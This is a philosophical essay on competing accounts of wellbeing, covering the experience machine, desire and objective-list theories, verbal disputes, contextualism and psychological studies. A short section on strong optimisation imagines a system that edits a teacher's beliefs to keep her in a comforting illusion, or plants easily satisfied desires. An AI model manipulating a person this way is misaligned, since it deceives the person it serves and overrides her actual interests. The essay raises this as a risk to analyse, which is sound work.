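Most people find the desire theorist's answer implausible. One repair is to count only desires about oneself, but that leaves out football fans who want their team to win as intensely as they want anything for themselves. Another is to require that the person be aware of getting what she wants. The stranger's recovery then doesn't benefit you, because you never learn of it, while the fans do benefit when they learn that their team has won. But this requirement also means that an undiscovered affair does the deceived husband no harm, and many people were drawn to desire accounts because they imply that it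 does. Some desire theorists keep the unrestricted view and accept that the recovery benefits you. Their disagreement doesn't depend on any missing fact about your state of mind, which is the same in both futures.

### The woman who counts grass

The other standard case comes from John Rawls in 1971. A brilliant mathematician understands every career open to her, but wants above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. She has no neurosis and no false beliefs. To make the comparison definite, we can add that she will enjoy counting a little and would enjoy mathematics rather more, but would still rather count.

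Given those feelings, a hedonist says that mathematics would be better for her. An informed-desire theorist has to say that counting would be better, because she knows the facts and most wants to count. Objective-list theorists favour mathematics, and would even if she enjoyed the two equally, in which case the hedonist would say they were equally good for her.

Some desire theorists hope that nobody fully informed would want to count grass, but it is hard to see why information alone must remove the desire. Heathwood reports the suspicion that people who expect this are assuming, without noticing, that informed people lose desires for things that aren't worth having. That assumption needs a standard of worth that doesn't depend on desire, so it gives up the desire account. Other desire theorists accept that a life spent counting grass can be good for the woman who lives it. They can add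 that it may still be a waste of talent by other standards.

A deeper objection is that the desire account gets the explanation backwards. People usually want to write a novel because they think writing one would be worthwhile, and their reason for thinking so isn't that it would satisfy a desire. A desire theorist can answer that this describes how wanting feels and leaves open what makes getting the thing good for the person. The objection still makes the account less natural than it first seems.

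### Objective lists and people who care for nothing on them

On an objective-list account, whether friendship is on the list does not depend on a person's attitudes, but her feelings can still affect her wellbeing, since many lists include pleasure. Defenders of the account must choose the items and explain why they belong.

Hooker lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He leaves out the appreciation of beauty and living a morally good life. *The Desirability of the Good* (Reichlin, 2025) lists friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy or freedom, and health. Reichlin doubts that pleasure as such belongs on the list, because it seldom gives lasting satisfaction. The two lists share four items and differ on the rest, so two list theorists could disagree about the wellbeing of a healthy man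 who sees no beauty in anything.

Hooker's method is close to the fixed-facts test. He imagines two lives as alike as possible except that one has more of some candidate good, and asks which is better for the person living it. If the life with more achievement seems better, he checks whether something else could explain the difference, such as extra pleasure or more friends. He thinks these needn't explain it, because people often sacrifice pleasure and friendship for an achievement, and some never learn that they succeeded. The method is good at isolating one thing at a time, but it relies on a judgement about which life is better, and a hedonist who imagines the same two lives will judge them equal.

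Others look for a principle behind the list. Perfectionists say that its items are good because they develop human nature, so that knowledge belongs there if seeking knowledge is part of what humans are. Reichlin wants something less ambitious. For him an item belongs if it is desirable, and he spells this out in five conditions:

- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most of those who get it welcome it, even if they didn't want it before.
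- The satisfaction it gives lasts.
- People who have it without noticing can come to appreciate what it does for them.
- They miss it badly when they lose it.

Psychologists could investigate much of this, such as whether reluctant people who make friends are glad of it ten years later. Even if they confirmed every condition for friendship, a hedonist and Reichlin could accept all the findings and still disagree about what they are evidence for. The hedonist could say that they show how reliably friendship makes people happy. Reichlin treats people's wants and satisfactions as evidence that friendship is good, but denies that they make it good.

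One argument for lists is that people asked what they want for their children tend to name several things, such as health, friends and knowledge, and don't suppose that these all reduce to one thing. Lists also give the answer most people want about the machine and the grass.

The most serious objection is that a list can count something as good for a person who gets nothing out of it. Heathwood describes a man who finds intellectual work completely hollow and is much happier doing carpentry and playing softball. It is hard to believe that he would be at all better off going through the motions of studying organic chemistry for its own sake, and nobody who loved him would urge him to. Reichlin replies that most reasonable people who try the goods on the list come to value them. That is probably true, and it would make people like the carpenter rare, but the test lets us stipulate that he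 never comes to value intellectual work. Reichlin accepts that such people may exist and holds that their indifference doesn't make the good any less good.

Hybrid theorists combine the two sides, holding that a person benefits when she enjoys something worth enjoying. Chemistry she doesn't want and grass she loves therefore both count for little. Heathwood tests this view with a friend who would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert and mildly pleased by Miles Davis. If Davis's music is worthy enough, the hybrid theorist has to say that the Davis concert would be better for her, but choosing it for her seems a strange way to treat a friend.

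### Three lives on one scale

An invented example puts the disagreement into numbers. Imagine three lives the teacher could lead, with every fact about them known.

In life A, the system moves her to an easy job and keeps her convinced that her marriage is happy. In life B, she does what she most wants, which is to stay at her present school and keep her late mother's house unchanged. She is often tired and sees few people. In life C, she leaves her husband, retrains, makes a difficult discovery in chemistry and has loyal friends, though she would rather have been teaching and the work wears her out.

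| Life | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: comfortable illusion | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| B: the life she wants | 50 | 85 | 45 |
| C: discovery and friends | 45 | 50 | 90 |

Hedonists rank life A first, desire theorists life B, and objective-list theorists life C. They could all accept the same description of each life, down to her mood on any given afternoon.

The numbers are illustrative, and putting them on one scale is an assumption, since nobody has shown that a point of pleasure equals a point of desire satisfaction. The assumption matters if someone tries to compromise between the accounts by adding the scores in each row. The totals are 150 for A, 180 for B and 185 for C, so C ranks first. But if a point on the objective list counts for only four fifths of a point in the other columns, B gets 171 and C gets 167, so B ranks first. C's objective-list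 score of 90 also depends on how friendship is weighed against discovery, and some philosophers doubt that there is any fact about how much of one equals a given amount of the other.

### How philosophers divide

Professional philosophers haven't settled on one account. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 report whether respondents would enter the experience machine. Of the 1,642 who answered, 76.86 per cent accepted or leaned towards "no" and 13.34 per cent towards "yes". Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

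A large majority is against entering the machine, but we can't tell from this which account of wellbeing they hold. Refusing is consistent with desire accounts and objective lists. It is also consistent with hedonism, since a hedonist might think the machine would be best for her but stay out because her children need her. A desire account could also support entering, for someone whose strongest desire is for wonderful experiences.

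Philosophers also describe the state of the debate differently. In 2014 Heathwood called the desire account one of the leading theories and quoted writers who thought it the dominant one. Reichlin reports growing attention to objective lists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if desire accounts do get the explanation backwards, the real contest is plausibly between hedonism and objective lists. In an earlier survey, Heathwood counted six broad approaches and found no consensus on any of them. This didn't worry him much, because large numbers of people have only recently begun sustained work on the question.

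### Ordinary agreement and strong optimisation

Heathwood's other reason not to worry was that people can know malnutrition and disease are bad for them without knowing which theory of wellbeing is correct. The accounts agree about many such cases because people tend to want what they enjoy and to enjoy getting what they want. The goods on the usual lists are also things that nearly everyone wants and that usually make people happier.

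An agent that searches harder for the best option has less protection, though the added risk is small if it searches only among ordinary options. Suppose the hedonist and desire scores of ordinary options follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.9. If the agent picks the best of ten options by the hedonist score, its choice will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on that score and 1.4 on the desire score. If it picks the best of a million, the figures are about 4.9 and 4.4. The gap has roughly tripled, but the chosen option is still excellent on both accounts.

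The larger danger comes from options that separate how people feel from whether they have what they want. The two normally go together because people eventually find out whether their desires are satisfied. A system that can edit the teacher's beliefs can prevent the teacher from finding out, and if it counts only feeling, it will rate a convincing illusion of a loving marriage as highly as a real one.

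At first, such a system can raise her score in ways that make her better off on every account, such as curing her insomnia or shortening her drive. Once it has made all of those changes, anything that raises the score further must leave her no better off, or make her worse off, on at least one rival account. A weak adviser never reaches that point, but a powerful one that keeps going will spend most of its effort on changes that are improvements on some accounts but not others.

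Under a different account, the search would reach a different outcome. An agent that maximises total desire satisfaction would have a reason to give the teacher strong new desires that are easy to satisfy, much as in Parfit's drug example. An agent that maximises a list containing only knowledge and achievement might push her through life C and on to a second discovery, however much she hated the laboratory.

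## Whether the disagreement is about words, about value, or has no answer

The fixed-facts test shows that a question can remain after everyone agrees about a person's psychology, but not what kind of question it is. When a hedonist and a desire theorist argue about the deceived husband, they may mean different things by "better off", or they may mean the same thing and disagree about what is good for people. It's also possible that "better off" has no single correct meaning. And when the question comes from an instruction, such as the school board's request to improve a teacher's wellbeing, the only problem may be that the board never said what it wanted. Each of these four situations would need something different to settle it.

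### Dropping the word

In 1907 the philosopher William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. James answered that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what you mean by "going round", and that once someone has distinguished the two meanings, there is nothing left to argue about. The man does go round the squirrel if that means being north of it, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

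In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what an expression means. His test is to ban the expression and see whether the disputants can state, in other words, a part of the original dispute that they still disagree about. If they can, they weren't just arguing about a word, but if they can't, they probably were. For example, people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree about everything else once they stop using the word "planet".

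To apply this to wellbeing, let "wellbeing-1" mean a balance of pleasure over pain and "wellbeing-2" mean the fulfilment of desires. The hedonist and the desire theorist will agree that the two husbands have the same amount of wellbeing-1 and that the deceived one has less wellbeing-2. To find out whether they still disagree about anything, we could ask them which kind of wellbeing a parent should hope her son has if he can't have both.

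In the blog post *Is Normativity Just Semantics?*, Chappell (2007) imagines that Alan has had more pleasure and Betty has fulfilled more of her heartfelt desires. If a hedonist who calls Alan better off means only that he is happier, and a desire theorist who calls Betty better off means only that more of her desires are fulfilled, each could accept what the other said. Chappell thinks they disagree about more than words. He suggests that a person's wellbeing is, roughly, whatever it would be "ideally rational to value" on her behalf, so the two theorists disagree about what to value.

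The blogger whom Chappell was answering objected in the comments that "rational to value" is no clearer than "wellbeing", and asked for a definition in more basic terms. The reply was that this kind of rationality may itself be basic. Chalmers explains why such an answer is sometimes legitimate. Consider a Kantian, who judges acts by duties, and a consequentialist, who judges them by their results. If we ban "right", "ought" and every related word, they can no longer say what they disagree about, but they may still disagree. Chalmers calls such disputes "bedrock" and thinks they are rare. By contrast, two people who agree on everything about an object in a garage except whether to call it a "car" have no deep disagreement.

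"Wellbeing" is probably not a bedrock word, since we can state the disagreement without it by asking what people ought to want for someone they care about. But the word "ought" in that question may well be bedrock.

Chalmers also points out that one sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between two people and a substantive dispute between two others. Some arguments about wellbeing seem to be about words. The philosopher Philippa Foot refused to say that helping the murderers Frederick and Rosemary West escape detection would have benefited them. Others think it obviously would have, because the Wests could have gone on doing what they enjoyed. If both sides stopped using the word "benefit", they might agree that the couple would have had more pleasure and that no parent should want such a life for a child. In that case, Foot would have been using "benefit" broadly, for whatever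 makes a life worth hoping for, and the others narrowly, for things like pleasure and health.

The parties can end a dispute of this kind by stipulating which sense of the word they mean. Then, as Cohnitz (2020) puts it, the right thing to do is to declare the dispute over. They could survey how people use the word to learn which sense is more common, but they don't need to do that to stop arguing.

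### Arguing about what is good for someone

Suppose the dispute continues after the ban. The hedonist still sees no reason, for the husband's own sake, to wish that his wife loved him, and the desire theorist sees a strong one. They then disagree about value, which argument might help resolve but further observation of the husband won't.

An argument can show someone that two of her beliefs conflict. Suppose a woman is a hedonist because she thinks nothing can be bad for a man unless it affects how he feels. She also believes that it is bad for him if his colleagues mock him behind his back, even if he never finds out and they treat him no differently. To resolve the conflict, she might give up her principle or decide that the colleagues behave badly without making him any worse off.

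Argument can also show, without empirical research, what a theorist has to give up to repair a theory. Adding the awareness requirement deals with the stranger's recovery, but the desire theorist then has to abandon the verdict on the deceived husband.

Such findings are philosophical knowledge, which comes from reasoning about what we already know or accept, while empirical knowledge comes from observation. The closest comparison is mathematics, because a mathematician can settle an old question without new data. Chappell holds that philosophical truth just is what this sort of inquiry would arrive at in the ideal limit. If he is right, and if there is a truth about wellbeing, a much better reasoner than any of us could discover which account is correct without making new observations.

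That is a reason for some hope, but mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof, and moral philosophers have no similar standard. A careful hedonist and a careful desire theorist can each follow every argument and accept every unwelcome implication of their own view. If neither has made a mistake in reasoning, then either one of them is wrong in a way that argument can't reveal, or there is no right answer. Stipulating a definition of wellbeing won't end their disagreement, because they disagree about which definition to choose.

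One commenter on Chappell's post doubted that the question was worth pursuing. He followed the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thought that I already have reasons to pursue something, such as that the work is interesting, and that its adding to my wellbeing gives me no extra reason. If the concept of wellbeing isn't important, the commenter argued, disputes about what it is are more or less terminological. This argument has some force when people decide about their own lives, but much less when an agent acts for somebody else, because the school board's system must distinguish what it does for the teacher's sake from what it does for her pupils or for the board.

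Philosophers also disagree about how closely wellbeing is tied to what people ought to do. *Normativity, prudence and welfare* discusses a view it calls the "package deal", which holds that talk about a person's welfare is normative in the same way as talk about what she ought to do for her own sake. If this view is false, someone could accept that hedonists are right about welfare and still sensibly ask why that should guide her choices.

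### Accounts that vary with the purpose

All of this assumes that wellbeing is one thing. Alexandrova (2017), in *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*, argues that philosophers spend too much effort on abstract theories that no counterexample can refute. She would rather they worked out what wellbeing is in the different circumstances that people and communities face.

Fletcher (2019), in *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, quotes the example she uses to support this. ("Prudential" here means concerning what is good for a person.) Three people judge how Masha, a heavily pregnant woman, is doing, and nothing in her life changes between their judgements. When she falls on the ice, a stranger asks how she is doing. She isn't in terrible pain and can get home, so he is justified in thinking that she is well. A close friend asks the same question, wanting to know whether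 Masha is depressed and whether she is fulfilling her hopes, and justifiably concludes that she is not doing well. A social worker checking on her as a new parent sees that she has money and people to rely on, and judges that she is doing well.

Alexandrova concludes that which goods count towards wellbeing, and how much of them someone needs in order to be doing well, depend on the context. On her view, called contextualism, a claim about wellbeing has a complete meaning only within a context. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, she says that a responsible definition should suit the goals of the project that uses it.

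*Well-Being and Pluralism* (Mitchell and Alexandrova, 2020) defends the view that there are several concepts of wellbeing, each right for some purposes. This is more radical than an objective list with several items, which is pluralist only in that it gives wellbeing several parts. A nurse caring for dying patients and a planner laying out a city may use concepts that hardly overlap. The planner needs to know about parks and sports facilities, but that information wouldn't help the nurse assess his patient's wellbeing. All the concepts may share a core meaning, something like how a person is faring, but it is too general to determine who is faring well.

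Two measures of wellbeing can therefore fail to correlate without either being defective, because they may measure different things. Mitchell and Alexandrova present their view as an alternative to the search for a single essence of wellbeing, but don't claim to have refuted that search.

Fletcher accepts half of the argument from Masha: "doing well" does shift with context, much as "tall" does. Someone might be doing badly compared with her friends and very well compared with most people alive. But a person's height stays the same whichever standard we use for "tall", and Fletcher thinks that what makes up wellbeing stays the same too. He suggests that the social worker is checking for things that normally lead to wellbeing or are needed for it, and that, if pressed, she wouldn't insist that money and contacts are all there is to living well. In other everyday cases, he thinks people are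 judging one aspect of a person's wellbeing, and he calls his alternative "aspectualism". Mitchell and Alexandrova reply that if the list of aspects is open-ended, it is hard to see how his view differs from theirs.

Hawkins (2019), in *Diversity of Meaning and the Value of a Concept*, doubts that the stranger is asking about wellbeing at all. When Masha says she is okay, she is telling him that she needs no more help and he can go. Hawkins's more important worry is that the social worker's standard, money and support, is useful only as long as it goes with a life that is good for the mother overall. We can't check whether it does without a concept of how her life is going, all things considered. Hawkins thinks we need to decide how we ought to talk about wellbeing, and that describing how people already talk won't settle that question.

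Hawkins and Fletcher seem right about Masha. The three people who ask after her want to know different things, but this could be so even if there were one correct account of wellbeing. The pluralist has a better case with the nurse and the planner, who each need a worked-out standard and would gain little from sharing one. Yet a council that can afford only one of a hospice and a park has to compare them. A pluralist can answer that this comparison is another purpose with its own general concept of wellbeing, and Mitchell and Alexandrova allow general concepts for particular purposes. But then hedonists and desire theorists can still argue about what that concept should include. *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism* proposes a compromise, a single account that is sensitive to context and based on a justified set of capabilities (roughly, what people are able to do and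 be).

A question about wellbeing could lack an answer in two ways. It might lack one only until somebody states a purpose, just as "Is she tall?" has no clear answer until we know whether she is a jockey or a basketball player. Or several accounts of wellbeing might fit equally well even after everyone has agreed on the purpose. Neither data nor reasoning could then settle which to use, and people would have to choose, knowing that others could choose differently without making a mistake.

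If the question has no answer, a better reasoner could still show that and rule out bad accounts, such as one on which agony is good for people. But it could not find out which of the remaining accounts is correct, just as a better telescope could not show whether Pluto is really a planet. This situation is hard to distinguish from a real disagreement about value that nobody has yet resolved, since in both cases intelligent people go on disagreeing for centuries.

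### When nobody said what was meant

The school board's request might be unsettled simply because its members were worried about the teacher's mood and never wrote that down. In that case there is a fact about what they meant, and the system can ask them. Chalmers notes that the meaning of a word matters in contracts and promises in a way that it doesn't in the squirrel case. He mentions a Monty Python sketch in which a man who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is only getting contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument.

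If the board replies that it meant her mood, the system has learned an empirical fact, though about the board members' minds and not the teacher's. If the members had never thought about it, the question prompts them to choose. They might also say that they meant whatever is really good for her. That would be a deferential goal, one that refers to an answer still to be found, and the system would still have to deal with the philosophers' disagreement.

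The system could ask the teacher as well, but a quick survey question may not be enough. Some economists defend questions about life satisfaction as democratic because people can apply their own values when they answer. Mitchell and Alexandrova object that such a survey involves no real conversation with people about what wellbeing means to them. It also gives them no way to reject the idea that a life is something to be satisfied or dissatisfied with, like a product.

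Sometimes there is nobody left to ask. If a donor who died in 1920 left money "for the happiness of the teachers of this school", the trustees can only read her letters and study how people used the word then. They may find that she had nothing more definite in mind and have to choose for her.

### The two friends of the deceived husband

Suppose the deceived husband has died and two of his friends, Ruth and Daniel, know everything about the affair. Ruth says he was as well off as he would have been if his wife had loved him. Daniel says he wasn't.

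We could ban "well off" and similar phrases, and ask Ruth and Daniel whether, thinking only of him, they wish his wife had loved him. If Ruth says "Of course, I only meant that he was never unhappy", they were arguing about words. If she doesn't wish this for his sake, they disagree about value. Daniel might then ask her to imagine choosing a wife for her friend on his wedding day. One will love him and the other will pretend perfectly, with everything else equal. If Ruth has no preference, her view is at least consistent. If she would choose the loving wife, she has to say for whose sake. One of them may change their mind without learning anything new about the marriage.

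Contextualism can explain why the husband's doctor, who only wanted to know whether he was eating and sleeping, could truthfully say that he was well without contradicting Daniel. But this doesn't resolve the disagreement between Ruth and Daniel, who are asking the same broad question for the same purpose. Their question lacks an answer only if the all-things-considered concept of wellbeing doesn't settle his case. An ideal reasoner who found that it doesn't could tell them that he had as much pleasure as a man whose wife loved him, that he lacked the love he wanted, and that there is no further fact about how well off this made him. They could still choose what to say in a eulogy, but choosing wouldn't tell them anything new about his wellbeing.

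Now suppose he is still alive, and his daughter hires a carer and tells her to "make sure Dad's all right". The carer finds letters from the wife's lover and wonders whether to tell him. She can ring the daughter, who may explain that she meant only his meals and his pills. The carer then knows what the daughter hired her to do, but Ruth and Daniel could hear the call and still disagree about how well off he is.

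## Whether psychological evidence can favour one account of wellbeing

Ruth and Daniel know everything about their dead friend's mind, so more facts about him won't help them. They know much less about minds in general, including their own. A psychologist might find out why Daniel feels so sure that an undiscovered affair is bad for a man, or whether pleasure is the kind of thing Ruth takes it to be. But there is a short argument that no such finding could favour either of their views.

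### The argument from equal predictions

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely on the one than on the other. A wet pavement is good evidence that it rained last night, but no help in deciding whether the rain came at two o'clock or three. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, makes this exact. For evidence E and rival hypotheses H_1 and H_2,

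P(H_1 | E) ÷ P(H_2 | E) = [P(E | H_1) ÷ P(E | H_2)] × [P(H_1) ÷ P(H_2)]

If E is equally likely on both hypotheses, the first bracket equals 1, and learning E changes nothing about how they compare.

Hedonism implies that a teacher's pleasure is good for her, but it implies nothing about how much pleasure she will feel. Similarly, the desire-satisfaction account doesn't imply that she wants to stay at her school, and an objective list account doesn't imply that she has friends. Every psychological fact about her is therefore equally likely on each account, so no such fact favours one account over another.

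The premise about evidence seems right. People also prefer some theories because they are simpler, but simplicity isn't a psychological finding. (The probabilities have to measure how confident someone should be. If hedonism is true at all, it is presumably true whatever happens, so it makes no sense to ask how often it is true.)

The premise about equal predictions is more plausible than it may look. *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp, 2003) distinguishes hedonism about wellbeing from psychological hedonism, the theory that people only ever pursue pleasure. If a soldier knowingly died for his friends and expected no pleasure from it, that would count against psychological hedonism. A hedonist about wellbeing can accept that this happened and say that the soldier gave up something good for him.

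But people's judgements about wellbeing are psychological facts too. Many people judge that a woman who writes a real novel is better off than her counterpart on the experience machine. If people have even a modest ability to recognise what is good for someone, they are more likely to make this judgement if hedonism is false than if it is true. Philosophers who use the machine against hedonism assume something like this, often without saying so. Psychologists can investigate what else might have produced the judgement.

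### What people say about the experience machine

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers reports giving Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, 66 of whom (84 per cent) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 71 per cent preferred reality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. They also tested less drastic offers, such as a pill that gives pleasant experiences, because people may object to being attached to electrodes for life for reasons unrelated to hedonism.

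People may refuse to enter the experience machine for reasons other than valuing reality, which is a problem for anyone who treats refusals as evidence that they value it. They may doubt that the machine would work, hate to abandon their families, or find the tank horrifying. They may also show status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested for status quo bias by reversing the offer. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells the scenario, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you want him to unplug you. When the real life outside was in a maximum security prison, 21 of 24 students chose to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco, half stayed. In another version, De Brigard stressed that life outside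 would be nothing like the life they knew, and 59 per cent stayed.

If contact with reality mattered most to people, far more of them should have chosen the real life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people dislike giving up the life they have, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends this reading, adds risk aversion to the explanation, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

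Reversing the offer makes the machine the status quo, so the bias remains but now favours staying plugged in. It is also unclear how much of the preference is a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith suggested that people want to keep the relationships they have, and *Experience machine experiments* notes that this could be a rational choice. Weijers defines status quo bias as an *inappropriate* preference for things to stay the same. A survey can measure how strongly people prefer the familiar, but whether that preference is inappropriate depends on what is good for them.

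Weijers tried to write a scenario that favours neither side. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will forget having chosen. When asked what is best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else, 54.5 per cent of roughly 80 students chose the machine.

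That is a large change from the 16 per cent who would accept Nozick's offer, but the status quo probably explains only part of it. In an earlier run, 75 of 124 students recommended the machine when Boris had been switching back and forth, compared with 45 of 93 when he had an ordinary real life. The difference is about 12 percentage points, roughly a third of the change from Nozick's version. Much of the rest may come from choosing for a stranger and from being told more about what life in the machine feels like.

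Weijers argued in an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. He drew a more modest and better supported conclusion from the Boris study, that answers to the improved scenario don't give strong evidence for or against theories on which only experience matters.

Even this may overstate the case for hedonism, because Boris's machine offers him far more pleasure than reality does. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) points out that someone can think reality is good for Boris and still recommend the machine because she thinks the extra pleasure is worth more. Rowland rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way and put it to 81 people recruited online, 73 of whom chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong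 box or thought that life there would be safer or more pleasant.

A convinced hedonist should have no preference between Boris's two lives, and the form had no box for "no preference". But people without a preference would presumably have split about evenly between the two lives, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. The survey can't show how much reality matters to people, since someone who thinks it matters only slightly would tick the same box as someone who thinks it matters more than anything. Weijers's result is more informative on this point, because it suggests that many people would give up reality for a large enough gain in pleasure.

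The experiments weaken the old argument that hedonism must be false because almost nobody would plug into the experience machine. They do much less to weaken the argument that compares two equally pleasant lives, because neither life is the status quo and people still overwhelmingly prefer the real one. Hedonists need an explanation for that preference other than status quo bias.

Crisp offers an evolutionary explanation of how we might have come to value achievement, and with it contact with reality, even if only enjoyment is good for us. Among hunter-gatherers, people who accomplished more probably won more food and esteem, and children learn their values from what others admire. Crisp acknowledges that there is also an evolutionary explanation of why we value pleasure, but he thinks the value of pleasure depends less on culture and other people's opinions. It isn't obvious that this makes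 our belief in it more reliable, since natural selection could have made pleasure look good to everyone for reasons unrelated to whether it is the only good.

An invented example illustrates what an explanation like Crisp's could achieve. Suppose a woman starts out 50 per cent confident in hedonism. She thinks that if hedonism is false, there is a 90 per cent chance that most people will prefer Boris's real life. If hedonism is true, she thinks the chance is 80 per cent if people have acquired a habit of prizing reality, and 20 per cent if they haven't. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they have.

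| What she has learned | Her confidence in hedonism |
|---|---:|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Most people prefer the real life | 36% |
| They prefer it, and they have the habit | 47% |
| They prefer it, and they lack the habit | 18% |

Learning about the habit raises her confidence in hedonism from 36 to 47 per cent, because it gives her another explanation for the preference. Taken alone, the habit is equally likely whichever account is true, so the argument from equal predictions seems to make it irrelevant, but such a fact can still matter in combination with another. Her confidence doesn't rise above 50 per cent, because explaining away a judgement against hedonism gives her no reason to believe hedonism.

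Philosophers can't assume that their expertise exempts them from these worries. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence that they are not immune to such biases.

More recent surveys ask about the accounts more directly. Brown and Potter (2024), in *Integrating the Philosophy and Psychology of Well-Being*, describe two studies by Bronsteen and colleagues, with 1,253 and 1,128 participants. People read about lives that varied in happiness, satisfied preferences and accomplishment, and rated from 1 to 7 how well each life went for the person living it. All three affected the ratings, and happiness had the largest effect. Brown and Potter worry that the first study had only about 46 people for each of its 27 combinations, and that its online participants don't represent the wider population. They also point out that a view on which all three count is a kind of objective-list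 account. If popular opinion is a guide to what wellbeing is, which hedonists will question, the result favours a list with happiness near the top.

### Wanting something and liking it

Evidence can also damage an account by showing that it relies on false psychology. If someone holds that wellbeing is the amount of a certain mental state, and no such state exists, she must either conclude that nobody has wellbeing or change her account. A version of an account that depends on a claim about minds predicts different facts from its rivals.

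The best-known relevant work is by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who with colleagues distinguished liking a reward, which is the pleasure it gives when it arrives, from wanting it, which is the motivation to get it. They judged whether rats liked a taste from facial reactions, such as licking their lips at sugar water. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the relevant brain regions stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips at sugar. Mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine tried harder to reach a sweet reward but did not show more signs of liking it. Berridge and Terry Robinson have used the distinction to explain addiction. They propose that repeated drug use can make the wanting system oversensitive, so that people crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

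A rat's facial expressions are only indirect evidence of pleasure, and applying the findings to people takes further argument. But if being drawn to something and enjoying it are also distinct in people, someone who judges what the teacher enjoys by how often she picks up her phone may be measuring only how strongly she is drawn to it.

None of this refutes hedonism, and research on pleasure may help hedonists answer the old objection that different pleasures share no single feeling. Crisp accepted in 2003 that introspection doesn't reveal one. Prinzing, in *How to Study Well-Being*, thinks that research by Berridge and others has since shown pleasure to be one phenomenon, and notes that Crisp later cited such work in reply to the objection. But pleasures that share a brain mechanism needn't share a feeling. A critic can also accept that pleasure is one phenomenon and still deny that it is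 the only thing good for us.

The distinction causes more trouble for hedonists who define pleasure in terms of desire, as Crisp did in 2003. On his definition, an experience is pleasant if the person having it desires it at the time because of how it feels. He added that the stronger the desire, the more valuable the experience, and that a desire can grow stronger because the person becomes more disposed to pursue its object. An addict may become more disposed to pursue a drug while the feeling it gives stays the same. Taken literally, his account then implies that the drug has become more valuable to the addict.

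Crisp can avoid this problem, because he says the definition would work equally well with "liking" in place of "desire". His example of someone who enjoys a faint whiff of scent but would be sick if it lasted shows that enjoying an experience doesn't require wanting more of it. A hedonist who makes this change should measure liking, not wanting. Berridge's work would help her improve her account, but not decide whether to be a hedonist.

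Desire theorists have a harder choice, because they must decide whether it is good for an addict to get a drug he craves but no longer enjoys. Parfit's imaginary drug raises a similar question, but this one concerns real people. Given Berridge's results, desire theorists also cannot safely assume that people enjoy what they want, or that their account will therefore stay close to one based on enjoyment in practice.

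But the account doesn't require satisfied desires to feel good, and the climber who cares little for pleasure was one of the reasons for holding it. The theorist does need to decide whether the pull that Berridge calls wanting is a desire in her sense. The sight of a syringe can set off a craving in a man who firmly wishes never to touch one again. She can count only his settled wish, or weigh it against the craving. Brain research may show that ordinary speech uses one word for two different things, but it can't establish which of them matters to his wellbeing.

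### Fitting theory and evidence together

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to settle on an account of wellbeing before looking at the evidence. Brown and Potter divide attempts to join the philosophy and psychology of wellbeing into three groups. In the first, researchers build a framework that covers both disciplines. In the second, philosophers borrow methods or theories from psychology. In the third, psychologists borrow from philosophy, as Carol Ryff and Burton Singer did when they drew on Aristotle to argue that a good life needs purpose and good connections with other people.

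Borrowing from Aristotle may lead psychologists to measure better things, but it doesn't test whether Aristotle was right. For evidence to favour an account of wellbeing, philosophers have to learn something from psychologists. Michael Bishop has made the boldest case that they can. In the blog post *R – E – S – P – E – C – T*, he starts from the claim that most people who have a concept of wellbeing generally succeed in talking about it. They may still be badly wrong about its nature, just as people once talked successfully about water without knowing what it was. Bishop's "inclusive approach" is therefore to look for something that philosophers and psychologists are all roughly right about when they study wellbeing. If we find it, the best explanation of their success is that this thing is wellbeing.

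Bishop finds self-sustaining networks of positive feelings, attitudes, traits and accomplishments. Suppose one of the teacher's lessons goes well. She is cheerful that evening and prepares the next lesson with more care. Her pupils respond to it, which cheers her up again. Psychologists have studied loops like this, in which success makes people happier and happiness helps them succeed. On Bishop's network theory, to be well off is to have such a network.

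Brown and Potter call the theory one of the most illuminating attempts to unite the two fields, but they see a gap in the argument for it. Psychologists may be right about positive networks even if wellbeing consists in something else, because the networks could be a cause or a reliable sign of wellbeing. A doctor who studies fevers can learn a great deal about infections without believing that an infection is a fever. So someone can set the psychologists' studies aside without having to say, as Bishop warns they must, that the research isn't about wellbeing at all.

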